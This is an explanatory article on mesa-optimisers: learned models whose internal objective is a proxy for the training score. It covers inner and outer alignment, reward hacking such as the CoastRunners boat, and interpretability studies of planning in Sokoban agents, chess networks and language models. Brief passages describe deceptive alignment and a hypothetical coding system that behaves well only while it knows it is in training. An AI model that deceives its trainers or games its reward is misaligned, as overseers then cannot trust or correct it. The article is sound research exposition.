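# Mesa-optimisers that pursue a proxy of the training score: when they arise and how they might be detected

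## Training scores and the objectives inside a trained model

A mesa-optimiser is a trained machine-learning model that itself runs a search, comparing possible outputs, actions or plans and picking those that rate highly on an internal objective. This objective emerges from training rather than being written by a programmer. Training selects models by a score, so the objective only has to produce good scores in the situations that training contains. It may therefore be a proxy, a quantity that correlates with the score in training but can diverge from it elsewhere. A model with a proxy objective could do well while conditions resemble training, then competently pursue something nobody asked for when they change. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term and most of the vocabulary around it. The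 paper is theoretical, and its conclusion describes the work as "still only speculative".

### How training selects a model

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by means of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Write $\theta$ for the whole set. Each setting of $\theta$ gives a different function from inputs to outputs, and training is a search for a setting that scores well. The training software starts from random values, runs the network on some data and computes a score $J(\theta)$, which for a network that labels images might be the negative of its average error. It then computes the gradient of the score, i.e. how much the score would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that raises it:

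$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The cycle repeats many times. People call the procedure gradient descent because raising the score is the same as lowering the error.

In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent that acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated maze. The agent's policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, where $\theta$ can be the weights of a deep network (*Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). After each step, the environment returns a numerical reward $R_t$. The return is usually the weighted sum of these rewards, $G = \sum_t \gamma^t R_t$, where the factor $\gamma$ (normally a little below 1) makes later rewards count for less (*Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, 2022). The training score is the expected return, which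 is the average of $G$ over everything that might happen when the policy runs in the training environments. The training distribution is the range of situations those environments produce and how often each occurs. A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the situations the model meets later.

Reward affects a policy only through updates to its parameters during training. Once training stops, the policy computes its actions from what it observes, and, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, those actions no longer depend on the training score. If the reward function were deleted, the policy's behaviour would not change unless the reward was one of its inputs.

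### Optimising, and having been optimised

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of possibilities for elements that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through parameter settings, and so does a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves. A bottle cap holds water well because its designer searched among possible shapes, but the cap runs no search itself, so it is not an optimiser. Similarly, training optimises image classifiers for low error, but the classifiers generally do not search for anything themselves.

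The bottle cap example comes from Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, which credits Abram Demski with the idea. Filan was criticising definitions under which a system optimises a quantity if that quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were absent or did something random. By that standard, the cap optimises for water in the bottle, and Filan's liver optimises his bank balance, since without it he would earn nothing. Both conclusions look wrong, and Filan concluded that a good definition should refer to the algorithm inside the system. He did not have one, and in a later review of the post he wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had developed one. The 2019 definition only partly fills this gap. It is clear enough for a chess program, whose source code contains a list of moves and a scoring function. For a network with billions of weights, someone still has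 to decide what would count as a search, or as an explicit representation of an objective.

If training produces a network that searches, there are two optimisers: the training process, called the base optimiser, and the network, called the mesa-optimiser. ("Mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta", to mean one level down instead of one level up.) Gradient descent selects parameters by the training score, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective, while the network's own search selects outputs by the mesa-objective. They add that the mesa-optimiser is the network itself, described by the kind of algorithm it runs, and not a smaller agent inside it.

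They also define a behavioural objective, the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve. More exactly, it is the objective that would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Anything has a behavioural objective in this sense, even the bottle cap, whose objective is trivially to behave like a bottle cap. An observer can estimate a behavioural objective by watching the system, whereas a mesa-objective is internal and exists only if the system runs a search guided by it. So evidence that a model behaves as if it pursued a proxy is not yet evidence that it contains a search aimed at that proxy. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives enough structure for coherent objectives to appear in behaviour, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

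### The red-door maze

Suppose developers train an agent to find its way through mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In every training maze the doors happen to be red, and nothing else is. Hubinger and colleagues use this toy case to show how an objective can go wrong under a perfectly good reward. Compare the actual reward with an alternative:

$$O_{\text{base}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reached a door, } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

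$$O_{\text{alt}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reached something red, } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

On the training mazes, these two functions give the same reward in every episode, whatever the agent does. If the developers swapped one for the other, every reward and every update would be the same. They therefore cannot tell from a high training score which of the two objectives the agent has learned, if it has learned either.

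Now put the agent in a maze where the door is blue and some red objects are not doors.

| What the agent does | Score on "reach a door" | Score on "reach something red" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigates to the blue door | 1 | 0 | Competent, right goal |
| Navigates to a red object | 0 | 1 | Competent, wrong goal |
| Wanders or gets stuck | 0 | 0 | No competence |

A mesa-optimiser is robustly aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the training score across environments, as with an agent that reliably finds the blue doors. It is pseudo-aligned if the agreement holds on the training data but not reliably beyond it, as with an agent that reliably finds red things. (In an extreme form of pseudo-alignment, deceptive alignment, the model scores well in training as a means of protecting or later pursuing a different objective.)

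The 2019 paper mentions loss of competence only in a footnote, but it calls for a different remedy from a wrong objective. An agent might plan using a learned model of how the maze responds to its moves and a learned estimate of which outcomes are good. If it gets stuck because its model of the maze is poor, improving that model should help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that the same improvement can do harm when the estimate of what is good is wrong, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

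A single walk to a red object does not show that an agent has a mesa-objective. A policy that had only learned to turn towards red patches in its field of view would take much the same path through a simple maze, but it would do no search and so would have no mesa-objective. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) avoids this difficulty by defining goal misgeneralisation through behaviour, as competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new setting after training on a correct score, whether or not the model represents a goal internally. Reaching the blue door is not conclusive either, because an agent that headed for any rectangular frame would also reach it but might fail in a maze with windows.

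### The analogy with evolution

Biological evolution is the usual real-world example. To a first approximation, it selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, and most organisms act on heuristics that selection has shaped. Human brains, however, also plan towards goals, and few people explicitly value how common their alleles are. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (Alexander, 2022) explains that sex was once a reliable proxy for reproduction, and that contraception broke the link without changing the sex drive. Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison as an evocative analogy and to some extent an existence proof, but they "do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny". *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) argues that evolution's failure to instil an abstract goal is very weak evidence that AI training will fail too, because evolution shapes a genome, which must then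 grow a brain in whatever environment it meets, whereas training adjusts the finished network directly. The essay accepts only that a selection process can produce something whose goals differ from the criterion of selection.

### Inner and outer alignment

The reward in the maze was correct, because the developers wanted the agent to reach doors and rewarded it for doing so. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the training score inner alignment, and the problem of matching the training score to the designers' intention outer alignment. If the red-seeking agent contains a search, its behaviour is an inner alignment failure. It would have been an outer alignment failure if the developers had wanted the agent to leave the building but rewarded it for reaching any door, including cupboard doors, and the agent had kept visiting cupboards.

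*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) later defined the terms more precisely. An objective function is outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, aim at what humans would want. Inner alignment applies only to mesa-optimisers. For models in general, Hubinger uses two other terms. Objective robustness means that the behavioural objective stays in line with the training score in new situations. An agent that runs to red objects lacks it, whether or not the agent uses internal search. Capability robustness means that the model still pursues its behavioural objective well in new situations, which an agent that gets stuck in the blue-door maze fails to do.

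Wentworth (2020), in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, objected that most supposed inner failures are failures of the rule used to select policies. If a policy that misbehaves after deployment was optimal in training, the developers' selection rule gave the highest score to a bad policy, which is an outer failure. If it was not optimal, a better-scoring policy existed and the optimiser failed to find it. Wentworth argued that an inner optimiser poses a separate problem only in this second case, by exploiting the weaknesses of an imperfect search such as gradient descent. The red-seeking agent scores perfectly on red-door mazes, so on Wentworth's account the fault lies with the combination of reward and mazes. He also classed contraception as an outer failure, because fitness in the ancestral environment was a poor proxy for fitness in the modern one.

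The argument holds if the selection rule includes the training data, and the replies challenged that premise. Richard Ngo commented that no training environment is identical to deployment, so including the data would make nearly every problem in deployment an outer alignment problem. Hubinger replied that his definition of outer alignment covers the objective function but not the training data.

The dispute is about more than words because, as Shah and colleagues point out, two parameter settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ can both score well on the training data and still behave differently on other data. Which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) and on chance, for instance in the random starting weights. So a score can be correct on every training example without determining which objective the model learns.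 The maze reward is correct even for blue doors, but no blue door appeared in training.

In an update, Wentworth conceded that he and his critics had been using different definitions. His restated claim is that outer alignment, full optimisation and the absence of generalisation error together give alignment. Part of the objection still holds, and it matters in practice. Generalisation error occurs in models with and without an internal search, so preventing search would not by itself stop an agent from pursuing red objects. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) makes a similar argument and proposes to reduce the whole alignment problem to one of generalisation.

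Sorting failures into inner and outer is also harder than the maze suggests. *Pop quiz* (Shah, 2023) describes an AI system that writes changes to a codebase and earns a reward when human programmers accept them. During training the programmers always judge correctly. After deployment the system forces humans to spend all day approving useless changes. Most of a group of more than ten full-time alignment researchers called this an outer failure. Shah then gave a version in which the system had noticed that it was in training and had written useful changes as a trick. Almost everyone called that an inner failure, although it is the same story with more detail. The classification is unclear because the score has no agreed meaning outside training. It could be the quality of the code as a programmer judges it, or the probability that a programmer clicks "accept". The maze does not have this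 problem because a short program defines the reward everywhere. Shah advises against classifying arbitrary failures this way, which seems right for systems that learn from human judgement.

Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, objects to the goal of making a model's objective match its loss function. A loss function can usefully shape a network's circuits without capturing everything the developers want. Making the model care about exactly what the loss function measures is then unnecessary, and might be harder than the original alignment problem. On this view, some mismatch between the mesa-objective and the training score is acceptable if the resulting objective is a good one.

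### The contrast with reward hacking

Reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, occurs when an agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that the agent often optimises the objective exactly as specified, which exposes a flaw in the specification. The classic case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) cites as an example of a misspecified reward function. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly. According to DeepMind (2020), the agent also received reward for hitting green blocks along the track, so its best policy was to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly.

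When a program computes the reward, checking the score during the bad behaviour usually shows which of the two problems is present. The circling boat earns a high score, so the reward needs to change. The red-seeking agent earns nothing in the blue-door maze, so changing the reward would not help, and the agent needs to be trained in different mazes.

The word "proxy" can obscure this, because much of the literature on reward hacking uses it for the training score itself, which stands in for what the designers want. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports one formal definition, under which a true reward and its proxy are hackable if some policy does strictly better than another by the proxy but strictly worse by the true reward. In the maze, the proxy is redness, which stands in for the training score.

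*AI Deception* (2025) illustrates the difference with two students. One copies homework to get a good grade, while the other has internalised "getting an A+" as a goal and cheats in the final to achieve it. The comparison shows how a goal might persist after the incentive has gone, but the second student wants the grade, which corresponds to the score itself rather than to a proxy such as redness. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers it entirely possible for both failures to occur together, with developers specifying a goal imperfectly and the model then generalising badly from it. Correcting the reward would then fix only one of the two failures.

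## When training produces a model that searches

Gradient descent selects only for score, so a network will learn to search only where search is an efficient way to score well. The alternative is a large set of heuristics, which are responses that training has tuned in advance and that the network applies without comparing options. In noughts and crosses, a few simple rules give perfect play, so search would not improve it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues set out which tasks and training methods should favour search. They expected learned search mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Since then, several groups have found planning inside trained networks, though it is less clear whether any of it meets the 2019 definition.

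### A toy model of tuning and search

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidate policies, so ten bits narrow it to about one in a thousand. They suppose that any given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply these in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can supply them at run time by searching for a good action in its current situation.

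Suppose an environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has $P$ bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Building a search that supplies $x$ bits in any situation costs $f(x)$ of them. The remaining $P - f(x)$ bits go on tuning, and since no habit helps in more than one kind of situation, each kind gets only a share of $1/N$. If training maximises the total for each situation, it picks

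$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x, \qquad f(x) \le P$$

A bit of tuning helps in only one kind of situation, whereas a bit of search helps in all $N$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $f'(x^*) = N$, so improving the search is worthwhile until one more bit of search would require $N$ bits of training. This condition does not depend on $P$, so in this model longer training favours search only by making possible a search that needs a lot of training.

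As an invented example, let $f(x) = 10x^2$ with a budget of $P = 10{,}000$. Then $f'(x) = 20x$, and $x^* = N/20$.

| Kinds of situation ($N$) | Best search ($x^*$) | Training bits spent on building it | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 200 | 10 | 1,000 | 55 | 50 |
| 600 | 30 | 9,000 | 31.7 | 16.7 |

With 20 kinds of situation, the search adds a tenth of one per cent. With 600, it nearly doubles the total and takes up nine tenths of the training budget. (Just above $N = 630$ the budget runs out, and $x$ stays at about 31.6.)

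Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable simplifying assumptions. One of them, that habits never transfer, is false for most tasks. In chess, a habit of protecting the queen helps in nearly every position, so the relevant $N$ is the number of distinct kinds of position, which may be far smaller than the number of positions. They concede that $N$ is vague for reasons like this.

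They also assume that $f$ does not depend on $N$, because optimisation is a general algorithm that looks much the same in any environment. This seems doubtful for any search with limited computation, because efficient searches exploit the structure of their problem. For example, finding the longest path through a network of one-way roads is easy if the roads never form a loop, but very hard in general. Training would have to build such knowledge into the search, and a wider range of situations would probably require more of it. If $f$ rises with $N$, the advantage of search shrinks. Without an estimate of $f$ for a real network, the model can indicate which conditions favour search, but not the threshold at which training would produce it.

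The direction does suggest training many systems on narrow tasks, instead of one system on everything, as a precaution. But narrow training reduces variety, which also helps to separate the intended goal from its proxies.

### Other conditions for learned search

Search can also be a short way of writing down a complicated policy. Training methods tend to favour simple networks, partly through explicit penalties and partly because neural networks are biased towards simple functions. A procedure for finding a path through any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in one very long maze. If the pressure towards short descriptions is strong enough, training on that one maze could therefore produce a general maze-solver, even though $N$ is 1. The effect should be largest where details vary but one strategy covers them, as tree search does in chess and Go, and smallest where there is no such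 structure to compress, as in a classifier trained on random noise.

People often act by weighing options, so a network that predicts people may need machinery for representing that process, and it could then use the same machinery to choose its own outputs. Hubinger and colleagues extend the point to any human-generated training data, which now includes the text used to train large language models. The argument is speculative, because a network may be able to use a rule of thumb to predict that a traveller will book the cheaper flight, without simulating how the traveller compares the options.

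Gradient descent may not find a search procedure even if that procedure would score well, because each small step has to raise the score, at least approximately. A search needs some way to generate candidates, predict their results, rate them and pick one, and having only half of these parts may not raise the score at all. If the first 1,000 bits used to build the search in the toy model bring no benefit, search gives no net gain at $N = 200$ and loses almost 50 bits per situation at $N = 20$.

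A larger network can express more algorithms, so training has more ways to reach one that searches. A lookup table that stores a separate answer for every input can never learn to search. But a smaller network is under more pressure to compress its policy, which can also favour search. Memory favours search more clearly, because a recurrent network, which feeds its internal state from one step into the next, can store partial results and continue a long computation.

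A speed penalty should have the opposite effect. Search moves work from training to run time, so penalising run-time computation favours models that learn heuristics during training instead. It also affects which proxies training favours, since some are quicker to compute than the true goal. Hubinger and colleagues speculatively conjecture that a Boolean circuit that solves a problem with the fewest possible gates, or the fewest possible layers, cannot be a mesa-optimiser. In practice, a speed penalty would probably reduce performance most on the tasks where search is most useful.

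### Built-in search

Developers can also write the search themselves. The strongest chess and Go systems in 2019 combined Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written procedure that explores promising moves and the replies to them, with a learned network that evaluated those moves. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the more optimisation the hand-written part does, the less benefit there is in the network learning to do its own.

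If the learned part supplies only the objective, developers also know where the objective is and can train it directly, for instance by comparing its ratings with the rewards. The red-door problem remains, because the training data do not determine what the learned part will rate highly in other situations. If it had learned to rate positions by how close they are to red things, a hand-written planner would find efficient routes to the wrong objects.

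Building search into a system may not prevent its network from learning to search either. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero uses Monte Carlo tree search, and its developers train its network to match how often that search explores each move. The network has to reproduce the results of a search in a single pass, and it did learn to look ahead.

### A Sokoban agent that plans

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied a network called DRC that plays the game well after model-free reinforcement learning, meaning that its developers gave it neither a model of the game's dynamics nor a search procedure. It has only about 1.3 million parameters, but it has memory, it repeats its internal computation three times before each move, and one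 version was trained on 900,000 different levels. On the 2019 account, these features make it a likely place to find search.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets those plans influence its actions. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's internal activations, to predict for each square whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, a longer route that worked replaced an infeasible one. When the researchers held the agent still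 for five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate.

A probe can decode information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built levels with a long route and a short route that the agent normally takes. They added the activation pattern that their probes associated with "never" along the short route, and the pattern for the direction of travel at the start of the long route. With edits to the third of the network's three layers, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of trials, against 27.8% for edits made from random probes. In levels where the edits were meant to send a box by the long route, they succeeded in 80.6% of trials, against 4.1% for random probes. Edits to the first layer worked less well for boxes, with 56.2% success against 31.5% for random probes.

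This is good evidence that the network contains plans and acts on them, but the evidence that it evaluates them is weaker because it consists mainly of examples. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They could predict box movements in their own DRC network up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. However, they found no representation of how good each plan was, and the benefit of extra thinking time did not vary with the number of positions a standard search algorithm would have to explore. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

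Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, then studied the same network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that they could read its plan without probes. The network's hidden state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board, and 59 of them hold the plan. A channel for "right", for example, is active on squares from which a box or the agent will move right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%, while doing it to a random 37 of the 59 cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

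The weights between the channels show how the plan forms:

1. The network marks a few squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets, which start the path segments.
2. Small patterns of weights, applied at every square, extend each segment one square at a time. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Obstacles produce negative activations. These travel back along a segment and erase it, which lets another route emerge.
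4. Where two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the weights responsible for this, both routes stayed active.

The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. When the researchers multiplied its path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level, which suggests that it had learned more than stored responses to familiar layouts.

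Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist and that this network is one. They describe a mesa-optimiser as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning, which is looser than the 2019 definition. The network also seems to search by that stricter definition, since it builds several candidate routes, prunes the bad ones and lets the rest compete. This goes well beyond what the 2024 study found.

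It is harder to say whether the network explicitly represents an objective. The researchers liken the path activations to a value function, since positive signals spread from targets and negative ones from obstacles. But the agent loses 0.1 of reward with every step, and the activations take no account of a route's length. The network prefers short routes only because they usually connect first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. Part of what looks like the agent's objective is therefore a by-product of how its search runs. The researchers regard this mismatch with the reward as benign. The network is the strongest candidate for a mesa-optimiser among these agents, and it qualifies if the target markers and path activations count as an objective, but it is reasonable to require a separate function that scores finished plans, in which case it does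 not qualify.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible in 2019 that a network that plays chess well without built-in search would have to learn something like a tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this kind of search in the policy network of the chess engine Leela, which turns a position into move probabilities in one pass. Even without the engine's tree search, this network has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It processes each of the 64 squares as a separate unit, so researchers can examine what information it stores for each one.

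Researchers tested a chess network on 22,500 puzzles that a weaker network had failed. Each puzzle had one best line of three moves: the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. The researchers used activation patching, in which they ran the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy, then transplanted activations from the second run into the first. Transplanting the activations for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the first move's destination and the altered square, transplanting the activations for the most sensitive remaining square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

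They also found an attention head (a component that moves information between squares) that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting a single number in this head to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

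Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play, and say they did not test whether the network compares several, "what one might call *search*". *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) partly addressed this question. In puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network switch to the other. A comparison of lines would produce that result, but so might two separate heuristics that each favour a move. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, though the probe's accuracy there was low. The mechanism varied a great deal with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues singled out mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, and much less in other patterns. This mechanism looks less like one general search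 procedure than the Sokoban network's algorithm does.

The 2019 account assumes that a mesa-optimiser's objective determines its behaviour. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) gives a reason for caution about this assumption. The researchers read off which move each of Leela's layers would play, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the winning move but the final output did not. These puzzles showed all the signs of look-ahead, but the later layers favoured safe, quiet moves, while most of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network against this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

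Leela's network has a second output that predicts who will win. In 97.0% of these failures, this output gave a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network chose. So the network contains something like an objective, but its choice of move does not always follow it. Look-ahead is one of several influences on that choice, and a habit can override it. Under the strict definition, Leela's ability to look ahead is well supported, the evidence that it compares lines is partial, and no one has demonstrated a link between the two and an explicit objective. More generally, someone who found a search inside a network and knew what it was searching for would still need to check how much of the network's behaviour the search controls.

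### Planning in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers first train it to predict the next one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, sometimes plans possible rhymes before writing a line of poetry, rather than improvising until the last word. After a first line that ended in "grab it", features (activation patterns with a recognisable meaning) for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The researchers also injected other planned words in 25 poems, and the model ended its line on the injected word in 70% of cases. They found planned words in only about half of the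 poems they examined, which may reflect the limits of their tools.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) proposed a stricter test, in which an internal representation counts as a plan only if it causes a particular later word and also shapes the words in between to fit it. One task was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to choose "an" before it reaches "accountant". Among five Qwen-3 models, only the largest (14 billion parameters) chose "an" reliably, while the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the "accountant" features made the right article less likely, and amplifying them fivefold helped even models that had failed. In rhyming couplets, the same models often represented a rhyming word in advance but seldom chose the preceding words to fit it.

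*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found an even wider gap between holding information and using it. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the swap had almost no effect, because these models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they generated the rhyming word. Size does not explain the difference, since *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering the rhyme at the line break works in the much smaller Gemma 2 9B, though not in Llama 3.1 8B.

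Training on prediction can evidently produce planning, at least over the length of a sentence. This does not show that the models search. "Rabbit" and "habit" are competing candidates, but none of these experiments found a model generating alternative lines and rating them by an objective. The models are also small by current standards, and Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal. An agent that reasons in writing can list and compare plans in the text, in which case part of any search happens outside the single pass that these methods inspect.

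Another line of research uses the word "mesa-optimisation" differently. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn to carry out a form of gradient descent as they read. Given a series of example inputs and outputs, the network fits a linear rule to them and applies the rule to a new input. This fits the wording of the 2019 definition well, because the computation reduces an identifiable quantity, the error on the examples. But the search is for a rule that fits some data, and it involves no actions and no preferred state of the world. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore do not count it as agentic, and Jenner and colleagues call it algorithmically quite distinct from look-ahead.

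### Whether a competent proxy-seeker has to search

How much these unclear verdicts matter depends on whether the danger comes from search. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger said he defines optimisation by internal search because a model that searches a large space of options selects strongly for whatever meets its criterion, so it matters a lot what the criterion is. He has also held that a model needs some internal search to have an objective that can fail to generalise while its abilities still do.

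Rohin Shah, whose behavioural definition of goal misgeneralisation does not mention search, disagreed with that last claim. He argued that heuristics that look nothing like search can also generalise competently, and that an observer can still infer a behavioural objective. For example, a small network that has learned to walk to the nearest key compares no plans, but it will collect keys in rooms it has never seen, including rooms where keys are useless. In the discussion of *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, one participant made a similar complaint and proposed dropping the search requirement and calling a network a mesa-optimiser whenever it is useful to interpret it as having goals. The strict wording might even exclude humans, since presumably no part of the brain holds an explicit objective function that the rest maximises.

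Shah's point seems right, and Leela's mixture of look-ahead and habit also makes a sharp boundary look artificial. But widening the definition has a drawback, because some remedies depend on the mechanism. For example, correcting an explicit objective is only possible in a network that has one.

Search can also let a model pursue a wrong objective in more situations than habits would. In the toy model, habits tuned for $N$ kinds of situation contribute nothing in a kind that was absent from training, whereas search still contributes its $x$ bits. Real heuristics transfer better than that, so the difference is a matter of degree. Still, the key-collecting network would probably stop at the first locked door, while a planner with the same objective might look for a way round it.

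## Three ways a proxy can track the score

A mesa-objective affects the training score only through the policy it leads the model to choose. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues write this as one search inside another:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

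The formula assumes that gradient descent (the outer search) and the model's own search (the inner one) are both perfect. Since the mesa-objective appears only in the inner search, training can keep a proxy if the policy that best satisfies it also scores well. Hubinger and colleagues call this proxy alignment and describe it with causal graphs, in which each node is a quantity and an arrow from one node to another means that raising the first quantity raises the second.

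### Side-effect alignment

Suppose developers reward a robot for clean floors, and its mesa-objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. The graph has one arrow:

sweeps of a dusty floor → clean floor

The robot tries to sweep as much as it can, and the score rises as a side effect. This works in training only if sweeping raises the score and the robot can't add sweeps in a way that does more harm than the sweeping does good.

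In Hubinger and colleagues' example, the robot gains a way after deployment to make the floor dusty again. It scatters the dust it has collected, sweeps it up and repeats. Each sweep still cleans the floor, but the robot can now create more sweeping to do by dirtying it. Sweeping could also fail to clean the floor. If the floor were damp, sweeping might only smear the dirt around, and the robot would keep doing it anyway.

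### Instrumental alignment

Now suppose the mesa-objective is the amount of dust in the robot's vacuum cleaner. The arrow runs the other way, from the score to the proxy:

dust removed from the floor → dust in the vacuum cleaner

The robot cleans the floor as a means of getting dust. For this proxy to track the score in training, cleaning has to yield dust and be the easiest way to get it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine that the deployed robot comes across a potted plant and vacuums up the soil instead.

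Suppose the robot's score is the number of grams of dust it removes from the floor in an hour. The floor holds 300 grams of dust, which the robot can collect at 5 grams a minute. In training, all the plant pots are on a shelf out of the robot's reach. Later, somebody puts them on the floor, where the robot can suck up their soil at 20 grams a minute.

| Policy | Score before | Dust in cleaner before | Score after | Dust in cleaner after |
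|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum the floor for an hour | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Spend the hour at the plant pots | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |

Before the change, a robot that maximises dust picks the first policy and scores 300, as a robot that maximised the score would. After the change, it picks the second and scores nothing. Neither policy's score has changed. Vacuuming the floor still yields 300 grams of dust, so the arrow still holds, but the pots now yield more. If the soil had come up at only 4 grams a minute, the pots would have yielded 240 grams and the robot would have kept cleaning.

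Instrumental alignment therefore depends on how raising the score compares with every other way of achieving the proxy, including ways the developers have not thought of. A side-effect proxy is a little safer in this respect, because a new way of sweeping dusty floors still cleans them, unless it also does some damage. But an instrumental proxy also fails if raising the score no longer helps achieve it. If the developers replaced the vacuum cleaner with a mop, cleaning would no longer yield any dust, and the robot would have no reason to clean.

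If the robot went to the plant pots, that would not show that it contains a search. The same is true of the walk to a red object in the maze. The graphs describe which objectives are compatible with a good score, whether they are behavioural objectives or mesa-objectives.

### Common causes, and the dustpan puzzle

In the general case, some quantity $X$ raises both the proxy and the score:

proxy ← $X$ → score

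Suppose a robot's mesa-objective is the smell of lemon, and its detergent is lemon-scented. Mopping produces both the smell and a clean floor, although neither causes the other. For the smell to track the score in training, mopping has to reliably produce both, and it has to be the best way to produce the smell. If the robot finds an air freshener, it sprays the room and leaves the floor dirty. If somebody buys unscented detergent, the robot stops mopping because mopping no longer produces the smell.

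The general case combines the two special ones. The robot mops to produce the smell, which is the instrumental part, and the floor gets clean as a side effect. Hubinger and colleagues get side-effect alignment by setting $X$ to the proxy itself, and instrumental alignment by setting $X$ to the score. The red-door maze also fits the general case, because walking to the red door satisfies both "reach a door" and "reach something red", even though being red does not make something a door.

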